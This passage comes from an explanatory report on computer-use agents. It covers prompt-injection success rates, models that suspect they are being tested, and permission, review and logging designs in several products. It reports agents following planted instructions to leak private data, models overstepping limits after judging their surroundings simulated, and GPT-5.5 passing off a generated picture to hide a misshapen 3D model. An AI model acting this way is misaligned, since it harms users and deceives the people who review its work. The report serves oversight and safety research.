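Adding a channel can raise this maximum but can't lower it if the other values stay the same. Those values may change, though, because the agent can use a second sense to check the first. For example, a screenshot could show that a sentence in the page's text is invisible to human readers, which is a good reason to distrust it. An extra sense therefore always adds a route for attackers but doesn't necessarily make the agent less safe.

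Instructions in a picture or recording can still reach an agent when everything is converted to text, because text recognition and transcription preserve the words. The conversion lets a single text filter inspect all the instructions, but the filter may miss clues such as the appearance of a window or a change of voice.

An agent that observes more often takes in more content from strangers. With Li and Shi's interface, for example, a planted notification could reach the model even if it disappeared before the next screenshot.

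### Attack rates with and without safeguards

In Anthropic's early 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with or without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

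As in the comparisons of screenshots and commands, the two settings also differ in the available actions and the kind of work, so the difference in vulnerability can't be attributed to sight alone. The restrictions on the coding environment may have mattered more than the absence of pictures.

Later models resist prompt injection far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often a single attack attempt succeeded in computer use. Without extended thinking, the rates were 20.0% for Opus 4.6, 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.39% for Mythos Preview. With extended thinking, they were 17.8%, 12.0% and 0.43%.

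Low rates for single attempts can be misleading when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>

With q at 0.43%, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is about 58%. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts aren't independent. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Attempts seem to fail every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

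OpenAI's figures also depend on the number of attempts. On its internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

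None of these figures shows whether an instruction is more dangerous as text, as a picture or as speech. Gray Swan's result combines several kinds of work, and sound isn't among them. OpenAI's separate tests with images measure whether the model refuses harmful requests from its user, which is a different problem. A proper comparison would give the same agent the same task and the same planted instruction, once in an email, once in an image and once in a recording. It would also have to confirm that the agent had understood the instruction each time, since a model that can't make out the words will look safe. Weak hearing could pass for good judgement in the same way that weak ability did in *Just Do It!?*

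To help its models resist prompt injections and still finish the legitimate task, OpenAI trains them against an automated attacker that continually generates new ones. A separate filter can check for suspicious content before the model acts on it. A second model can review risky actions before the agent takes them. This works whether the injection arrived through text, images or sound, because the second model examines the action itself. The person who sets up the agent can also withhold input channels and permissions that the job doesn't require. For example, an agent that corrects spreadsheet formulas doesn't need a microphone or access to email.

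Planted instructions can also come from other agents. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent on a browsing task could find a message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

### Models that suspect a test

All these results apply to real work only if agents behave the same way there, but models' outputs increasingly express suspicion that they are in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found this suspicion in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum reasoning effort. At the next-highest setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence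 for or against Astra's alignment.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, both inside the model and in what it writes. A judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

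A model that behaves better during tests than it otherwise would will look safer than it is. But a model may also take risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing is real, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Those risks could do real harm if the model is mistaken. The UK AI Security Institute notes that, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went beyond their limits.

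Basing tests on real work makes models less likely to suspect a test, but they sometimes still do. In OpenAI's simulation of past Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests the improvement is real, but the exclusion works only if the models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

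## Deployed desktop agents and human supervision

In ordinary use, an agent works in a real person's accounts and files, and no grading script checks the result, so the person who asked for the work usually has to find the mistakes. The product's design affects how well they can do this, because its makers decide what the agent can perceive, which actions need permission and what record remains.

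### What the products perceive and where they act

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order in which Claude chooses its tools. Claude starts with connectors, which are direct links to services such as Gmail and Slack. If there is no suitable connector, it may work in a web browser. Its last option is to control the screen by taking screenshots and clicking and typing in the user's programs. Anthropic says that fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while using Slack's window takes much longer and leads to more errors.

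OpenAI has two such agents: ChatGPT Work for research, documents and other long tasks, and Codex for software development. OpenAI's *Computer Use* likewise recommends a direct link to a program where one exists. It reserves screen control for things that are hard to confirm from files or command output, such as a fault visible only in a window. Both companies therefore treat sight as the fallback for routine data access, even though their models now read screens well.

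Codex's screen control also relies partly on text. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, Codex uses a macOS accessibility feature, while most rival products in April 2026 combined screen recording with scripts and simulated clicks.

These agents receive speech mainly as instructions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had added voice to the ChatGPT desktop app so that people could assign tasks by talking. But an agent that accepts spoken instructions doesn't necessarily have access to the computer's audio, so it may still miss the new time in Dana's voice message. Talking to the agent doesn't let it see either, since OpenAI's Live voice mode does not support video or screen sharing.

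| Product | Ways of acting | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Connectors, browser, code, screen control | Code runs on Anthropic's servers, screen control on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | Code, screen control | The user's computer |
| ChatGPT Work on the web or a phone | Connected apps, remote browser | Remote computers |
| ChatGPT Work in the desktop app | The same, plus local files and desktop programs | Remote computers or the user's own |
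| Codex | Code, screen control | The user's computer, or OpenAI's for some coding tasks |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows why a product might combine code with vision. Anthropic says it can write a Mac program, launch it, click every button and take a screenshot of the result in a single conversation.

The user doesn't have to be at the computer. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced a way to assign tasks from a phone, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes Codex operating programs on a Mac whose screen is off.

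### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI presented computer use as one of the main features of GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". The company also showed them a video of someone in a chair directing a computer by voice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, called the interaction seamless but staged. The video illustrates what a spoken request can lead a computer to do, but a single demonstration does not show how often such requests succeed.

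OpenAI's announcement claims more specifically that tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web now finish 1.9 times as fast. This compares GPT-5.6 Sol in the existing version of Codex with Astra in an updated version, so the gain comes from the model and the scaffold together. The figure measures only speed, not whether Astra completed more of the tasks correctly.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that Astra is fast. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Astra in Codex took about 80 hours in total on 122 professional tasks, compared with 157 hours for Gemini 4 Carbon and 177 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three passed between 42% and 46% of the tasks. Astra passed 42.6%, well below the 59.3% OpenAI reported for Agents' Last Exam, though the two figures may come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules.

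An agent that is faster than other agents can still be slower than a person. In *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, the website TechFinitive asked ChatGPT to open the page-design program InDesign and create a new A3 page for a magazine cover. ChatGPT took two and a half minutes, longer than a moderately competent person would need. This was one task in one program, but it is the kind of small job people might consider giving to an agent.

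### Paid projects and everyday use

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects from professional freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The agents receive a written brief and the client's files. Human evaluators then compare each agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. Because the benchmark excludes work that requires contact with the client, it can't measure how well an agent handles questions or changes of mind.

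The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the benchmark appeared in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the July improvement came from having a second agent criticise each piece of work and send it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

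A few press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this figure covers only the 218 projects completed before US export controls interrupted the test.

The July results give no separate rates for visual and audio work, but they include examples. One client supplied a voice recording and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to match it. The newer models synchronised their animation with the voice more smoothly than earlier ones. Another client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, and Fable 5 modelled it with crude prongs. A third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 did the best work of the three models on the floor-plan project, but the Center for AI Safety judged none of Fable 5's three deliverables good enough to accept.

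Producing sound seems to be easier for agents than listening closely to it. The few successes in 2025 included creating sound effects and separating a singer's voice from the music, both of which suitable software can do without the model hearing anything. But according to the Center for AI Safety, the models it tested in July still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. Transcribing music requires hearing, and playtesting requires continuous observation.

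Agents succeeded slightly more often on projects that took people longer. On OSWorld 2.0, however, they completed fewer of the longer workflows. The likely reason for the difference is that freelancers spend many hours drawing or coding, which a model can do in minutes, whereas a longer office workflow gives the agent more sources and rules to keep track of.

Evidence about everyday use is thinner. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI brings Computer Use to ChatGPT so it can run tasks* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider article, reports that more than 600,000 organisations had tried Claude Cowork by May. That total would include any organisation that tried it once and gave up. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, tracks what clients ask freelancers to do, so it measures demand for human work rather than how well agents perform. The three-week study of blind people using OLLA on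 their own computers is more informative, because it recorded commands that people actually wanted carried out. The agent completed about half of them.

### Rules for permission and confirmation

Anthropic and OpenAI both require their agents to get permission to use particular programs and to take some consequential actions. The rules below come from the companies' help pages, mainly Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers the remote browser in ChatGPT Work.

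| Situation | Claude Cowork | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Using a desktop program | Claude asks first, and cannot use investment or cryptocurrency apps by default | The agent asks first, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" |
| Buying something | Anthropic recommends the mode in which the user approves actions | The remote browser should ask before any financial commitment |
| Deleting a file | Claude asks before permanent deletion, except during screen control | The remote browser should ask before actions that are hard to undo |
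| Stopping the work | The user can stop it at any time | In Codex, the user can stop it or take over at any time |

In Cowork, the user must click Allow before Claude can delete a file with its file tools. This protection does not apply when Claude deletes the file by clicking in a program, although the harm to the user is the same. By clicking, Claude can also reach files outside the folders the user connected. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations, but warns that this training is imperfect.

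Cowork users can choose to approve actions themselves, let Claude review them automatically, or skip approvals. But automatic review does not normally screen connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow".

Claude's actions in a permitted program can also affect programs it doesn't have permission to use. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave permission for Chrome. Anthropic can hide that Chrome window from Claude, but the page still loads.

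Codex also has some fixed limits. It cannot use screen control on terminal programs or on itself, because it could then bypass its own security rules. It also cannot enter an administrator's password or approve the computer's security prompts.

A user can start a task by voice but can't always approve the agent's actions that way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, people who talk to Work on the web or a phone must use on-screen controls to approve an action. This prevents a voice in a video from approving it, but it also interrupts hands-free work and requires a blind user to find the right button with a screen reader.

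### Takeover, separate machines and records

Letting the user take over is most useful when the agent reaches something it shouldn't see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a now-retired product that paused at a login page and asked the user to take control of its browser. The product took no screenshots while the user typed the password. It also had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain websites.

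ChatGPT Work handles passwords similarly. At launch its browser couldn't sign in to websites, but by August it could, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The browser runs on a remote computer, separate from the user's own tabs and saved passwords. Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* explains that the user types the password directly on the page and can watch the agent work. The browser then stays signed in for later tasks, so the agent can use the account without seeing the password.

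A separate machine limits what faulty code can damage, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do in an account it can access. Cowork runs its code in a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home or company network, but an email Claude sends from there still reaches its recipient. Anthropic makes the same point in its guidance and adds that screen control has no such barrier, because Claude works directly in the user's programs.

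Restricted accounts would address that weakness. If an agent has its own account with permission to edit only one calendar, it can't read salary files even if it misreads its instructions. By default, though, an agent in a signed-in browser has the same rights as its user, and a website may treat its clicks as the user's own. Anthropic suggests a dedicated working folder, which limits the agent's access to files but not its control of the screen.

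Action records matter most after something has gone wrong. Companies that use Cowork can send its activity to their own monitoring systems as it happens. Compliance logs for OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent included conversations but not the agent's individual actions, so an administrator could have read what an employee asked for but not found the click that caused the damage. Codex has a smaller gap, in that its review pane may not show a change made in a desktop program until the program saves the file.

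### What a supervisor can follow

Sighted people can follow an agent's clicks because it uses a computer much as they do, and they can take over the mouse when it goes wrong. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that blind users get little accessible feedback and can't easily follow the agent or take over.

However, screen control doesn't always give a sighted person anything to watch. On recent Macs, Cowork works in background windows by default so the user can do other things, and Codex can work behind a locked screen. OpenWork, a smaller Mac product, does show the agent's window and activity, with buttons to take over, continue or stop. It has no approval prompts for individual windows, so its safety depends more on someone watching.

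An agent is easier to interrupt when it clicks through a program on screen, but its changes are easier to check afterwards when it edits a text file. Someone watching an agent move a budget review from Tuesday to Thursday may see it open the wrong appointment and stop it before it clicks Save. If the agent edits the calendar file instead, the change is instant, but a comparison of the old and new files shows two altered lines, with the old and new times next to each other. A series of clicks leaves no record that short unless the product creates one. File edits lose this advantage when people can't read the file as text. For example, a reviewer has to play an edited video to check it.

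Long tasks make both kinds of supervision harder. StateAct averaged 155 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, so a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each turn would need about 26 minutes per task. Anthropic tells Cowork users not to expect to check every command, and to look instead for unexpected patterns, such as access to a file they never mentioned or a task that keeps growing. This advice is reasonable for catching an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, but it does little to catch one that opens the right receipt and copies the wrong amount, because those actions look normal.

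### How descriptions repeat mistakes

A written summary can reduce hundreds of actions to a few lines, and a reader may spot an error in it at once. For example, a user who remembers asking for Thursday would easily see the mistake in "I moved the budget review to Tuesday."

The summary is much less useful to someone who never heard Dana's message. If the agent misheard "Thursday" as "Tuesday", it will book Tuesday and then report that it followed Dana's instructions. Comparing the calendar with the summary won't reveal the error because the two agree. An automatic log of files and keystrokes is more reliable because the scaffold makes it without interpreting the task. The log would show which recording the agent opened and what date it typed, but the reviewer would still have to listen to the recording. A good record puts the original evidence next to the result so that the reviewer can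 compare them quickly.

Having another model review the work doesn't remove the problem. StateAct's final check passed most of the wrong results it examined. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index also overestimated how often models succeeded. It estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects acceptably, while human evaluators put the figure at 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge's estimate was 18.8% and the human figure was 8.3%.

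The bathroom project shows how a judge could be fooled. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator, but the actual three-dimensional model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who judged the picture alone would have been satisfied. Finding the deception required opening the model in the right program and looking around. Agents still do this kind of work badly, and the judge had much the same weakness.

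The human evaluators reached the same verdict 94.4% of the time, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version. Most users have no such reference, and may have delegated the task because they couldn't do it themselves.

### How often an agent should ask

Frequent confirmation gives a person more chances to prevent harm, but it helps only if the person reads the requests. Codex normally stops for approval before an action outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users became frustrated and switched the restrictions off. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand, through fatigue or lack of expertise. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had given standing permission for every command beginning with `python`, which allows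 almost any Python program to run.

These users work at an AI company, so inexperience with computers is an unlikely explanation. But the evidence comes from observing a workplace and mostly concerns the permissions people granted. A controlled study would prompt one group often and another rarely, plant errors in the agent's work, and count how many people in each group noticed them.

In an illustrative OpenAI sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required a person's approval. OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, has a separate model decide on these requests. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

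Whether a prompt is worth the interruption depends on what it might prevent. Let t be the time an approval takes, h the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the person notices, and L the time needed to repair the harm. Asking saves time on average if

h × d × L > t

If all seven refused actions were harmful, h is about 1%. If an approval takes 15 seconds, asking a person who notices every harmful action then saves time when the damage would take more than about 26 minutes to repair. For a person who notices half of them, the threshold is about 51 minutes. Repairing the damage from emailing confidential figures to the wrong client would easily take longer than that, but fixing a badly named draft wouldn't. The share of harmful actions a person notices, d, probably also falls as prompts become more frequent, since someone who has just approved a hundred harmless requests is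 likely to look less carefully at the next.

Auto-review avoids this fatigue but makes errors. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions and 90.3% of overeager ones, such as weakening security settings. It examines only actions that leave the sandbox, so it would not catch an agent ruining a spreadsheet in a folder the agent may edit. The user still grants permission to use a desktop program, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

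OpenAI says that Astra, when used in Codex, can ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes assumptions about minor points but waits for an answer on consequential ones. This works only if the model correctly identifies which points are consequential. Scheduled tasks are harder to supervise because the user may be asleep when a question comes up. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or are otherwise difficult to undo.

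For an expense claim, it would be sensible to let the agent read receipts and fill in the form without interruption, then stop once before submission. The user could then check each amount against a picture of its receipt while mistakes are still easy to correct.
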